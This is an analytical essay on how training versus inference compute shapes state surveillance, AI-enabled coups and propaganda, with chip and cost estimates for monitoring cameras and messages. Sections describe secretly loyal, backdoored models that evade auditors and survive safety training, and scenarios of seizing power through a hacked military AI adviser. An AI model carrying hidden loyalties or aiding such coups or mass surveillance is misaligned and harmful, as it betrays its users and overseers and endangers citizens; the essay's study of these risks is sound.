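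Barak thinks AI can scale up oversight as well as surveillance. Writing about OpenAI's contract with the American military, under which the company keeps its own safeguards in place, he argues that imperfect safeguards can still prevent mass surveillance because it takes so many requests. If a safeguard noticed only one improper request in 10,000, a programme that made 100 million of them would still set off about 10,000 alerts. But this protection works only while the company can see the requests. When a state runs an open-weight model in its own data centre, no outside company is watching, so inference capacity that a government owns is more useful for repression than the same capacity rented from a careful supplier.

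### Superior AI in a few hands

The main argument for training compute concerns coups. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in hacking, political strategy, persuasion and weapons design. It argues that few organisations are likely to have such AI. It cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and says that a developer whose AI automates AI research could pull far ahead. Governments might also merge the leading projects into one. Inside each project, a few executives or officials could demand unrestricted access. Their opponents would have nothing comparable, so this small group could seize power, even in an established democracy.

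The report describes several ways to gain power. A group could hack the autonomous weapons of the state's own army, or have AI design and build new weapons in secret. A head of state could use superior advice to win elections, exploit legal loopholes and remove checks on executive power one at a time.

A coup may not take much force. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters have to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. This is why plotters capture radio stations. Davidson thinks that control of 10% of a country's military AI could be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack the AI system that advises the army and use it to tell every unit at once that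 the coup has broad support.

This argument depends on having better AI than one's opponents, which is different from having a lot of training compute. A large cluster is one way to get that lead, but a president could also order a company to hand over its model, or a spy could steal the file of parameters. Lennart Heim told ChinaTalk that this file takes up only a few gigabytes or terabytes.

The group needs inference capacity as well as a good model. Forethought expects AI companies to be able to run millions or even billions of copies of human-level AI by 2030, and it relies on those numbers in its scenario where AI does years of weapons research in months. Research at that speed would take enormous inference capacity as well as superior AI, while political advice might take very little inference capacity.

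The argument applies more to seizing power than to routine rule. In a struggle for power, the other side has courts, parties, soldiers and AI of its own, so even a small lead could decide the outcome. A security service that reads citizens' mail doesn't have to outwit anyone of comparable strength. A regime could still use exclusive AI to detect plots against it or hack exiles' phones, but most of its daily work is more like that of Barak's tax agency. Forethought also makes this second argument, describing two uses of AI that would each require many AI workers. It observes that governments have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff, and that cheap AI labour would let leaders use those powers against selected opponents. After a coup, the new rulers could also use AI to replace striking workers and eventually their own allies.

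According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, named four tools of oppression: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice. Surveillance and personal propaganda require a model to process material about millions of people, while strategic advice requires only a few very good answers. The Decoder reports that his main worry about autonomous weapons and AI strategists was that too few people would have a "finger on the button".

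When Forethought published its report in April 2025, it said that the danger required AI far beyond what existed. Exclusive access to dangerous abilities became a practical matter in April 2026, when, as Leicht describes in *Cut Off*, Anthropic announced that it would give only a few selected companies access to Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills. OpenAI then limited access to a similar model, gpt-5.5-cyber. Leicht expects American security agencies to get many future models first. An agency with early access might find software flaws and exploit them before anyone fixed them.

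These models bring Forethought's hacking scenarios closer, but hacking an army's weapons amounts to a coup only if those weapons can fight without soldiers. The corrupted-adviser scenario requires only that an army rely on one AI system for advice.

The advantage may also be short-lived. Leicht thinks a restricted model will reach most users in some form within months. Developers also have a commercial reason to release models widely. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI companies earn their margins in the few months before competitors catch up, and that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve 100 approved companies. A few months would be long enough for a coup, but not for a lasting system of surveillance that relied on exclusive AI. The commercial reason for wide release doesn't apply to models that developers never intend to sell.

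Leicht also attributes unequal access to a shortage of inference compute. Each additional user of a frontier model leaves fewer chips for the others, so a developer may have to choose whom to serve even when it has no security concerns. A government that can make sure it is served first gains an advantage without having to train a model.

### Whom a model obeys

Whoever trains a model can influence whose orders it follows. Forethought uses "loyalty" to mean a model's tendency to serve one person or group ahead of everyone else, and it expects much of this loyalty to be open. It imagines a military robot trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but given no rule for when the two conflict. In a crisis, the robot might follow an illegal order. Leaders have an interest in such ambiguity, and better rules would be hard to write because people often disagree about what the law requires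 in a constitutional crisis.

A model's loyalty can also be hidden. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secretly loyal model as one that someone has deliberately made to advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who use or inspect it. The loyalty can be narrow, changing a single kind of answer after a particular trigger, or broad enough that the model looks for ways to help that actor in everything it does.

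Researchers have built only the narrow kind. The agenda describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) tuned open-weight models to favour a chosen actor under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models did not find the loyalty, even when they knew roughly what to look for. A related conference paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, says that people can already train such loyalties into open-weight models. The agenda leaves open whether anyone can build the broad kind. It also mentions xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's views before answering political questions. This case shows that a widely used model can give one person's views special weight without its users being told, but it doesn't show that anyone planted a loyalty, since the company said the behaviour was unintended.

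Changing whom a model obeys takes little compute. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 working at 40% of its 16-bit peak would finish in about a day and a half. The largest known training run used about ten million times as much compute. The main difficulty in secretly planting a loyalty in a company's main model is avoiding detection. As of early 2025, Forethought thought it would take so much technical work that colleagues would notice. It expected this obstacle to weaken as AI took over AI development, because an executive could then order AI systems to do the work. A secretly loyal generation of models could pass the loyalty on when it helped build the next.

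A government that wants an obedient censor doesn't need to hide the model's loyalty, so it can tune an open-weight model with a few skilled engineers and no frontier cluster. A government that buys or downloads a model for sensitive work, such as advising generals, may not be able to detect a loyalty instilled by whoever trained it, perhaps a foreign company or state. Further tuning might not remove that loyalty, since the agenda cites evidence that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. The capacity to train models domestically therefore gives a regime some protection against foreign influence, though not against its own engineers.

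Forethought recommends that armies develop their AI with several independent suppliers, so that no one can control all of it through a single hidden loyalty. Most countries don't have even one domestic frontier developer.

### More inference at each use or more inside training

Developers can spend extra inference when a customer uses the model or while they are still training it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, separated the two in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), because they have different consequences for who holds power. For inference at the time of use, he suggested a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

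effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of inference compute

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that used 10,000 times the normal inference would gain the equivalent of 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so it would perform almost like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The October revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) added that the gains often stop after inference has increased by a few orders of magnitude.

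Using more inference per task reduces the number of AI workers that a given set of chips can run. Amodei has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model can then run millions of copies of it. If the model needs 100 times more inference per task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks.

The cost depends heavily on how many questions the user has. Leaving out post-training and the factors of 6 and 2, Ord puts the total compute for training and use at

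total ≈ N × D + d × N × I

where N and D are the parameters and training tokens as before, d is the number of questions and I the tokens per answer. He takes N as 10¹², D as 10¹³ and I as 10³. Suppose a regime asks ten billion questions, such as whether each of ten billion messages is seditious. Training and use then cost the same, 10²⁵ each. If every answer takes 100 times longer, the total rises fiftyfold. Now suppose a group of plotters asks 1,000 questions. Its use costs 10¹⁸, and even answers 100,000 times longer would raise that only to 10²³, or 1% of the cost of training. A faction can afford to have a model reason at great length about a few decisions. A regime that judges everyone cannot.

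The other possibility is to use inference compute during training. A model reasons at length to produce good answers, and the developer trains a new model to give those answers directly, then repeats the process with the new model. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. In each round it played 25,000 games against itself, searching through many possible moves before each move, and then learned to predict the moves the search had chosen. After 40 days it reached a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with a little over 3,000 for the best humans. Without search it still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. Repeated training had given the program much of the benefit of search without the need to search, though searching during play still helped a great deal. In October 2025 Ord noted that no laboratory had yet visibly done the same with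 language models.

The two possibilities have different implications for control. Ord does not discuss every entry in the second column, but they follow from his argument.

| | More inference at each use | More inference inside training |
|---|---|---|
| **Unequal access** | Those who can pay for more chips get better answers | Those who can use the new model gain, and outsiders may not know that it exists |
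| **Open-weight models** | Somewhat less useful, except for a few valuable tasks | Very useful if someone publishes the improved model |
| **Number of AI workers** | Falls as each task takes more inference | Stays high, because the finished model answers quickly |

Using inference compute during training would therefore benefit both a regime and a faction. If the regime could obtain the resulting model, it would have a capable system that takes little compute to run on millions of routine cases. A faction inside the developer could have superior AI that nobody outside knew about.

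Ord originally wrote that heavy inference could make open-weight models much less valuable. He later revised this to say only that it would somewhat reduce their benefits and risks, and noted that a thief who wants just a few very good answers may find more models worth stealing. A government needs a large stock of chips to make full use of a free model that takes minutes of computing per answer, and one with few chips gains little from it.

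Anton Leicht's *The Politics of Inference Scaling* draws a similar conclusion about national independence, arguing that a country can no longer rely on importing models unless it has the computing power to run them. Leicht also worries that inference scaling makes it easier for a state to control its citizens' access to AI, since the best answers have to come from big clusters, which a state can lock down. Ord expects governments to find control harder, because operators can spread inference across many sites, which are harder to monitor than one giant training centre. They are making different comparisons. Running a large model takes dozens of linked chips, so there will be more sites to watch than there are frontier training clusters, but far fewer than if everyone ran good models on a laptop.

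In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025), Heim argues that a country with fewer chips can still train a competitive model by concentrating them on one project, but that its smaller inference capacity lets it put fewer "AI employees" to work. He credits the United States with roughly ten times China's computing capacity, though his chart, which gives the United States 77% and China 12%, suggests a ratio closer to six. Heim is writing about economic strength. Domestic control also depends on the share of compute a government devotes to it. A country with 12 units of compute that gives 10% to its security services provides them with more compute (1.2 units) than a country with 77 units that gives them 1% (0.77 units).

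The cost of inference is also falling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord's work, estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability drops very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, one model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on tests than in real use, so costs may fall more slowly for police work.

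Leicht's *Cut Off* explains why this helps some users more than others. Falling costs may make today's best model very cheap next year, but not the best model available then. A tax office can wait for the price to fall, because tax returns don't get harder to read when better models come out, but a faction trying to outmanoeuvre opponents who have the latest AI cannot. Censorship may be somewhere in between, since people keep inventing new ways to say forbidden things.

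Larger tasks can also make AI workers seem to be getting more expensive. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring the cost of inference as a fraction of the cost of a human doing the same job. A model uses more tokens to read a 300-page case file than a letter, but an official would also take longer to read the file. If inference remains a small fraction of the human cost, the government still has good reason to replace the official, even though the same chips can process fewer files than letters.

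### A limiting-factor model

A simple formula can combine these arguments. It is new here, and none of the authors above proposes it. If a government has access to a minimum adequate model for a task, then

tasks performed per day = the smallest of:

- the data available each day
- inference capacity ÷ inference per task
- enforcement capacity

If the government has no adequate model, the number is zero.

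Suppose a government wants to screen private messages and can intercept 50 million a day. Its chips can run the screening model on 20 billion tokens a day, which is enough for 20 million messages at 1,000 tokens each. Its 30,000 officers can each investigate ten alerts a day, or 300,000 in total, so if the model flags 1% of messages, they can keep up with 30 million messages. Inference capacity is the lowest of the three limits, so the government can screen 20 million messages a day and follow up every alert.

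| Change (millions of messages a day) | Data | Inference | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 50 | 20 | 30 | **20** |
| Twice the inference capacity | 50 | 40 | 30 | **30** |
| Twice the inference capacity, and a model that flags 0.1% | 50 | 40 | 300 | **40** |
| Original capacity, but each message takes 10,000 tokens | 50 | 2 | 30 | **2** |
| Original capacity, but encryption hides most messages | 5 | 20 | 30 | **5** |
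| No adequate model | 50 | none | 30 | **0** |

Doubling the inference capacity raises the result by only half, because the officers cannot keep up with the extra alerts. A more accurate model then helps even though it reads no faster. Distillation would also help, since a smaller model that used half the compute per message would have the same effect as twice as many chips. Once encryption leaves only 5 million readable messages, more chips and better models make no difference unless they help the government read the encrypted ones.

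More training has its largest effect in the last row. If the best available model cannot do the job, a better one raises the result from zero to 20 million. Adding any number of chips to run the old model leaves the result at zero, unless longer reasoning makes up for the model's weakness. An adequate model published by a foreign developer has the same effect as more training, but it may have a hidden loyalty.

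The enforcement figure depends heavily on the kind of control. An officer has to visit or question a suspect, but a benefits office can stop a payment by changing a record. Administrative control can therefore use far more inference than domestic coercion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which a dictator has a completely loyal robot army and police force. Enforcement would then depend on the number of robots instead of the number of willing officers, and would probably also need a lot of inference.

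The formula counts only work the state actually does. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that people who believe a system sees everything will censor themselves, so a government can gain obedience from monitoring it never carries out. That effect can disappear quickly once people see the system make mistakes.

A faction planning a coup may have only a few hundred questions to ask, so the number of chips it has is unlikely to limit it. It needs a model that can find weaknesses the other side has missed, or give better advice than the other side's AI. More training compute helps if it extends that lead, and more inference compute helps if the model can get better answers by reasoning longer. If the faction wins and wants to screen 50 million messages a day, it will face the same limits as the government it replaced.

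## Estimates of the computing power that nationwide monitoring would take

In the screening example above, a government needed 20 billion tokens a day to read 20 million messages. Reading everything 1.4 billion people write would take about 350 times as many tokens, and watching every camera in the United States would take about 43,000 times as many.

### Every camera in America

Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, an essay that the show's host, Dwarkesh Patel, published in March 2026, estimates that AI could watch every surveillance camera in the United States for about $30 billion a year. Patel assumes:

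- 100 million cameras
- one frame from each camera every 10 seconds
- 1,000 tokens per frame
- 10 cents per million tokens read, the price of a fairly good open-weight model that accepts images

Each camera then sends 8,640 frames a day, which come to 8.64 million tokens and cost 86 cents. All the cameras together produce 864 trillion tokens a day, at a cost of $31.5 billion a year.

Patel argues that American law already lets the government buy much of the data people share with banks, phone carriers and email providers, and that it has lacked only the staff to go through it. He also thinks that refusals by AI companies would delay mass surveillance by a year or so at most, because a government could soon run an open-weight model "definitely smart enough to note-take a camera feed". This argument favors inference compute over training compute as the measure of a state's capacity. But the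 10-cent price is for an open model of early 2026, whereas Patel expects open models to be good enough for mass surveillance by late 2027 or 2028.

Patel's estimate is in dollars. To convert it into chips, suppose that the model has 10 billion active parameters and that the chips run at 40% of their peak 8-bit rate:

- 864 trillion tokens × 2 × 10 billion FLOP ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day, or 6 × 10²⁷ a year
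- one H100 at 40% of peak ≈ 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 6.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day
- chips needed ≈ 250,000 H100e, running day and night

Monitoring the cameras for a year would take about twelve times as much compute as the largest known training run. It would require less than 2% of all AI chips sold by January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which serves Anthropic and Amazon, has roughly 700,000 H100 equivalents, a capital cost of $35 billion and 1.1 gigawatts of power. A little over a third of this one data centre, with a capital cost of about $12.5 billion, could process the footage.

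The 40% figure is optimistic, and a model of that size may be too weak. The LMSYS test of a DeepSeek model with 37 billion active parameters is more realistic. In that test, H100 servers processed about 23.5 million input tokens per chip per hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that an H100 on a one-year contract rented for $2.35 an hour in March 2026, so processing a million input tokens cost about 10 cents, the same as Patel's price. At that speed, the cameras would need 1.5 million H100s, about a tenth of the chips sold by January 2026. Patel's dollar figure is therefore fairly accurate, but that money would pay for either a small model running very efficiently or a good one on six times as many chips.

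### The messages of 1.4 billion people

Text takes far less computing power. Suppose a government reads 5,000 tokens a day, or ten letters of 500 tokens, from each of 1.4 billion people, roughly the population of India or China. The total is 7 trillion tokens a day. With the same small model and the same 40%, reading them takes about 2,000 H100e. At the speeds in the DeepSeek test, it takes about 12,400.

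At 10 cents per million tokens, the monitoring would cost $256 million a year, or 18 cents per person. A year of reading would use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. A country with a tenth of the population could do the same monitoring with 200 H100e.

About 13,600 of Nvidia's weaker H20 chips could replace the 2,000 H100s, and many governments could afford that many. So for basic screening of text, differences between countries in inference capacity may matter little above a low threshold. A capable enough model and access to the messages would matter more. Few countries have the 250,000 H100e needed to monitor video, let alone that many to spare.

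### Larger models, long histories and investigating agents

The starting assumptions are modest, and a government that wanted better results would soon need more chips. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Change | American cameras (H100e) | Messages of 1.4 billion people (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 250,000 | 2,000 |
| Model with 32 billion active parameters | 810,000 | 6,500 |
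| Live reading, with the busiest hour at three times the average | 250,000 | 6,100 |
| Earlier material read again | 1.5 million | 63,000 |
| Agents investigate one person in 1,000 every day | 530,000 | 5,900 |

The cameras send as many frames at three in the morning as at noon, so their peak load equals their average load. People write much more in the evening than at night, so a government that reads messages live needs enough chips for the busiest hour.

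"Earlier material" means the five previous frames from the same camera, or the person's messages from the previous 30 days. A model that sees one message at a time will miss a plan that two people discuss over a week, but rereading a month of messages every day multiplies the number of tokens by 31. It also adds some computation that the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter omits, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. The government could instead keep a 1,000-token summary of each person that the model updates daily. Reading would then take only about 2,500 H100e, but the model would have to write 1.4 trillion tokens a day. At the writing speed in the DeepSeek test, about 2,800 tokens per second per H100, that takes another 5,800 chips. The total of about 8,300 is still much smaller than 63,000.

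If an agent makes 100 requests per investigation, each with 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and the model has 32 billion active parameters, investigating 1.4 million people a day adds about 3,900 H100e to the text case. In the American case, investigating one person in 1,000 means 340,000 people a day. If each agent also reviews a day of footage from 100 cameras, the number of chips needed roughly doubles.

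Using AI agents to investigate all 1.4 billion people every day would take almost four million H100e, about a quarter of the chips sold by January 2026. Such a system would be more like a secret police officer for every citizen than a filter. It may become feasible before long. Epoch AI wrote in October 2026 that the build-out of AI compute could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

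These changes multiply, so a 32-billion-parameter model that reads everyone's last 30 days live, at three times the average load, needs about 600,000 H100e for text alone. A government could also cut the camera total sharply by putting cheap chips in the cameras to discard frames in which nothing had changed. If they discarded 95% of frames, the starting case would fall to about 13,000 H100e. Estimates of this kind are accurate to within a factor of ten at best, and they depend more on what the model has to read than on which chip is used.

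### Reviewing every tax return

Administrative control takes very little inference, because people file a tax return once a year but pass cameras all day. Suppose a tax agency receives 150 million returns a year, about as many as the US agency does, and uses a model with 32 billion active parameters because the work needs judgment. For each return, the model reads 100,000 tokens, including supporting records, previous returns and the relevant rules, and writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a decision.

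Reading the returns would take 15 trillion tokens a year, about as many as the text case uses in two days. This would require 38 H100s running all year, and the writing would require another nine. At $2.35 per chip-hour, the whole job would cost about $1 million a year, or less than a cent per return. The agency would need about 280 chips if it had to decide every return within two months of filing. If human officials spent an hour on each return, it would need 83,000 of them working full time.

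A full investigation of every taxpayer, with the 100 agent requests described above, would still take only about 1,100 H100e and cost $23 million a year. Reviewing 12 million benefit claimants every month would take the same computing power and cost the same, because it comes to 144 million cases a year.

Almost any state could find the chips for this, so national chip stocks would be a poor measure of which governments could automate their tax or benefit offices. Appeals might be harder to handle. If 2% of taxpayers contested the decision and an official spent two hours on each appeal, the agency would need about 3,300 people for appeals alone, although an authoritarian government could abolish them.

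### The cost of writing propaganda in 2023

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much language models could save a propagandist who writes short social media posts. Musser took wage and workload figures from reports and job advertisements about Russian operations such as the Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts. Workers there earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives an average of 44 cents per post.

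In the main scenario, a model drafts posts and a person approves them:

cost per usable post = (w ÷ (α × L) + c) ÷ p

Here w is the hourly wage, L the number of posts a person writes per hour, α how many times faster a person can review a post than write one, c the cost of inference per draft, and p the share of drafts that are usable. Musser took α to be between 2 and 10, based on studies of programmers, and c to be between $0.0006 and $0.024. Because nobody knew the true values, Musser ran the model with 10,000 random combinations.

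At the middle value of each range, writing a post by hand costs 36 cents. If three quarters of the drafts are usable, a machine-assisted post costs about 9 cents, of which 8 cents is labour and just over 1 cent is inference. Musser found that, on average, a model saved money once a quarter of its drafts were usable, and that a very reliable model could cut costs by up to 70%. For a campaign of 10 million posts with three quarters of drafts usable, the average saving was $3 million, with a 95% range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

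Musser also asked whether a state should train its own model. In one example, a free model is tuned for $600 and 85% of its drafts are usable, while a new model costs $4.6 million to train, the estimated cost of GPT-3, and all of its drafts are usable. The new model saves only about a cent per post, so it pays for itself after roughly 410 million posts. In Twitter data for October 2018 to December 2021, only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had more than 10 million posts attributed to them. China was the state most likely to post enough to recover the cost, given an estimate, cited in the paper, that its government fabricates 448 million social media comments a year. But Musser said a better free model would probably appear before even a large state had recovered the money.

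The same free models make it harder for a company to deter propagandists by detecting them and closing their accounts. If the propagandists' only alternative is writing by hand, the company has to catch about 4% of posts to make its model not worth using. Once a slightly worse open-weight model exists, detection can add at most about $740,000 on average to the cost of a 10-million-post campaign.

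Since then, inference for this purpose has become almost free. In Epoch AI's older price data, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens when it appeared in March 2023. By February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 18 cents per million and scored higher on a test of general knowledge. Suppose a model reads 1,000 tokens of context for each post at 10 cents per million and writes 40 tokens at 40 cents per million. Then 448 million posts a year would cost about $52,000, compared with nearly $200 million to write them by hand at Musser's average cost.

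Musser thought in 2023 that most campaigns would still need people to check the drafts. Language models now write well enough that a propagandist who cares mainly about volume can probably skip the check, which removes most of the remaining cost of writing. The propagandist still has to pay to maintain fake accounts and get people to read them. Musser's cost model leaves out these expenses, which Musser thought could be larger than the cost of the text.

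The finding about training has become stronger. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year, while a state that writes propaganda with a free model could save at most tens of thousands of dollars on inference by training its own. Governments may still want to train a model for loyalty or secrecy, but they would hardly do so to save money on posts.

### Does the price fall tenfold a year?

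Patel expects the cost of camera monitoring to fall to $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028, because a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper each year. He writes that by 2030, monitoring the whole country might cost less than remodelling the White House.

Epoch AI's latest data support the rate for AI in general. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model scored 75% on a set of very hard science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year.

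Other measures give much lower numbers because they ask something different. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, joined 21,024 posted prices to test scores:

- The price of the same model fell about 10% a year.
- The price of a given quality fell by about half.
- The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer reasoning models used more tokens faster than tokens got cheaper.

Zhu's quality-adjusted figure depends heavily on which tests are included. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it moves the yearly price change by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the estimated fall of 0.73. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest market tier and every 1.55 years for the middle one, with no clear trend for flagship models. Tunguz (2026), in *The Unsustainable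 Subsidy*, reports that the list prices of budget models went back up.

The price of reaching a fixed score is the closest match to the camera case, since the job doesn't get harder each year. But the price of the camera job will probably fall more slowly than the average. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall 75-fold a year just after AI reaches a new level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Describing a picture is an old, cheap ability, so its price is probably already falling at something like the slower rate.

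Second, much of the fall in price comes from cheap models getting better. Epoch AI's older data put the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-3 at $60 per million tokens in November 2021, 20 cents in December 2023 and 7 cents in October 2024. Patel's 10 cents in 2026 is no lower, though it buys a far better model, and that improvement doesn't help a police force whose old model was good enough. According to *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, open-weight models, the kind a government would run itself, have also fallen in price much less than models in general.

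The price would have to fall to 0.1 cents per million tokens to reach Patel's figure of $300 million. An H100 rented at $2.35 an hour and running at 40% of its peak speed can process a million tokens for 1.6 cents in chip rent alone, using a model with 10 billion active parameters. The government would need a model with about 600 million parameters, chips at a sixteenth of the price, or far fewer tokens per frame. Some combination of these is quite possible, though perhaps not within two years.

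The table starts from Patel's $30 billion and applies four different rates.

| Yearly fall in price | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye, average) | $2.3 billion | $180 million | $1 million |
| 10-fold (Patel) | $3 billion | $300 million | $3 million |
| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye, after two years) | $6.4 billion | $1.4 billion | $60 million |
| 2.1-fold (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | $14 billion | $7 billion | $1.6 billion |

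For watching cameras, a rate between those in the last two rows looks more likely than Patel's. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a large state could afford the system by 2030, so the exact rate mainly affects when the system becomes affordable and which smaller countries can follow.

### Scarce chips and rising demand

Chips became more expensive to rent over part of the same period. SemiAnalysis reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, from a low of $1.70. Akash Network, which rents out chips, gives a median of $3.38 an hour in August 2026 for chips rented on demand, which usually costs more than a yearly contract.

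The shortage slowed the fall in inference prices but didn't stop it. Roodman and Bye's science example runs to mid-2026, so it already includes the higher rents. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September 2026 that tokens were still getting cheaper. A 40% rise in rent is small compared with even a fivefold fall in the computing a task needs.

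Scarcity matters more for how many chips a government can get. In early 2026, half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. A government with $30 billion could not have rented 1.5 million H100s that spring. It would have needed to own them already, take them from domestic companies, or wait. In a shortage, the chips within a government's reach are therefore a better guide to what it can do than its budget is. New supply helps buyers who can wait. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

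Governments may also respond to lower prices by monitoring more closely. Analyzing one frame per second instead of one every ten seconds would cancel out a tenfold fall in price, as would replacing a small model with a reasoning model. Zhu's finding that the price per task stopped falling suggests that private buyers have already done something similar.

### What the estimates leave out

Patel's estimate covers only the cost of reading frames. Having the model also write a 50-token note about each frame, at four times the per-token price of reading, would add $6 billion, and the estimate omits other costs that are harder to calculate.

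Shops, landlords and households own many of the 100 million cameras, and some record only to a local disk. To get the footage, a government would have to buy it, pass a law requiring owners to share it, or break into the systems that hold it. The network load could be manageable. A camera that sends one 100-kilobyte frame every ten seconds uses only 80 kilobits per second, though all of them together would use 8 terabits per second. Encryption similarly limits access to messages.

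**Storage.** At the same frame size, the cameras produce 86 petabytes a day. Keeping 30 days of footage takes 2.6 exabytes. The bare disks would cost about $50 million at $20 a terabyte, not counting servers, copies and replacements. Storage costs little compared with inference in 2026, but it could become a major cost by 2030 if inference gets cheaper as fast as Patel expects. The messages of 1.4 billion people fill only about 28 terabytes a day.

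**False alarms.** The cameras send 864 billion frames a day. A model that raised a false alarm on one frame in a million would raise 864,000 a day. Many would come from consecutive frames of the same scene, and software could merge those. But one in a million is a very low error rate for judging what people in a blurred picture are doing.

If an officer needed ten minutes to dismiss each false alarm, the work would fill 18,000 eight-hour shifts every day. Allowing for holidays and days off, this would take about 29,000 staff, not counting those needed to visit or arrest people. At $100,000 each, they would cost $2.9 billion a year, which is a tenth of Patel's cost estimate for 2026 but almost ten times his estimate for 2028.

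## Experiments on how capable a model has to be for control tasks

The cost estimates assume that a cheap model is good enough for the work, which experimenters can test by giving weaker and stronger models the same task. If performance keeps improving with training compute, that would favour training compute as the predictor of control, but if it levels off once a model is adequate, that would favour inference compute. So far the evidence favours inference compute for persuasion and for sorting posts in widely used languages. The evidence is less clear for identifying anonymous people, and a better model could matter a great deal when the targets are very rare.

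### Changing people's minds

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in Britain discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The smallest model had half a billion parameters, and the largest included GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group.

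To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers gave a set of open-weight models the same basic post-training. They also tested several ways of making a given model more persuasive:

| Change | Effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute, with the same post-training | +1.8 |
| A scoring model picks the best of several replies (open-weight models) | +2.3 |
| Further training on successful conversations (open-weight models) | +0.3, not significant |
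| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Information about the person | +0.4 |

Among models that AI companies had post-trained in their own ways, ten times more training compute added 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points. That is more than the 3.2 points that the trend across all models predicts from a hundredfold increase in training compute.

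The scoring model was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the scoring model chose one. This raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The paper concludes that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way. But the scoring model was a tuned version of GPT-4o, so the method still relied on a large model. Open-weight models have since overtaken GPT-4o, and a government could probably use one instead. Writing 12 replies also takes 12 times as much inference as writing one, so part of the gain that the paper credits to post-training came from extra inference.

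The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate only 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The scoring method lowered the accuracy of the open-weight models by about 2 points. The false claims did not seem to cause the gains in persuasion, since telling a large Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The number of claims did matter, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

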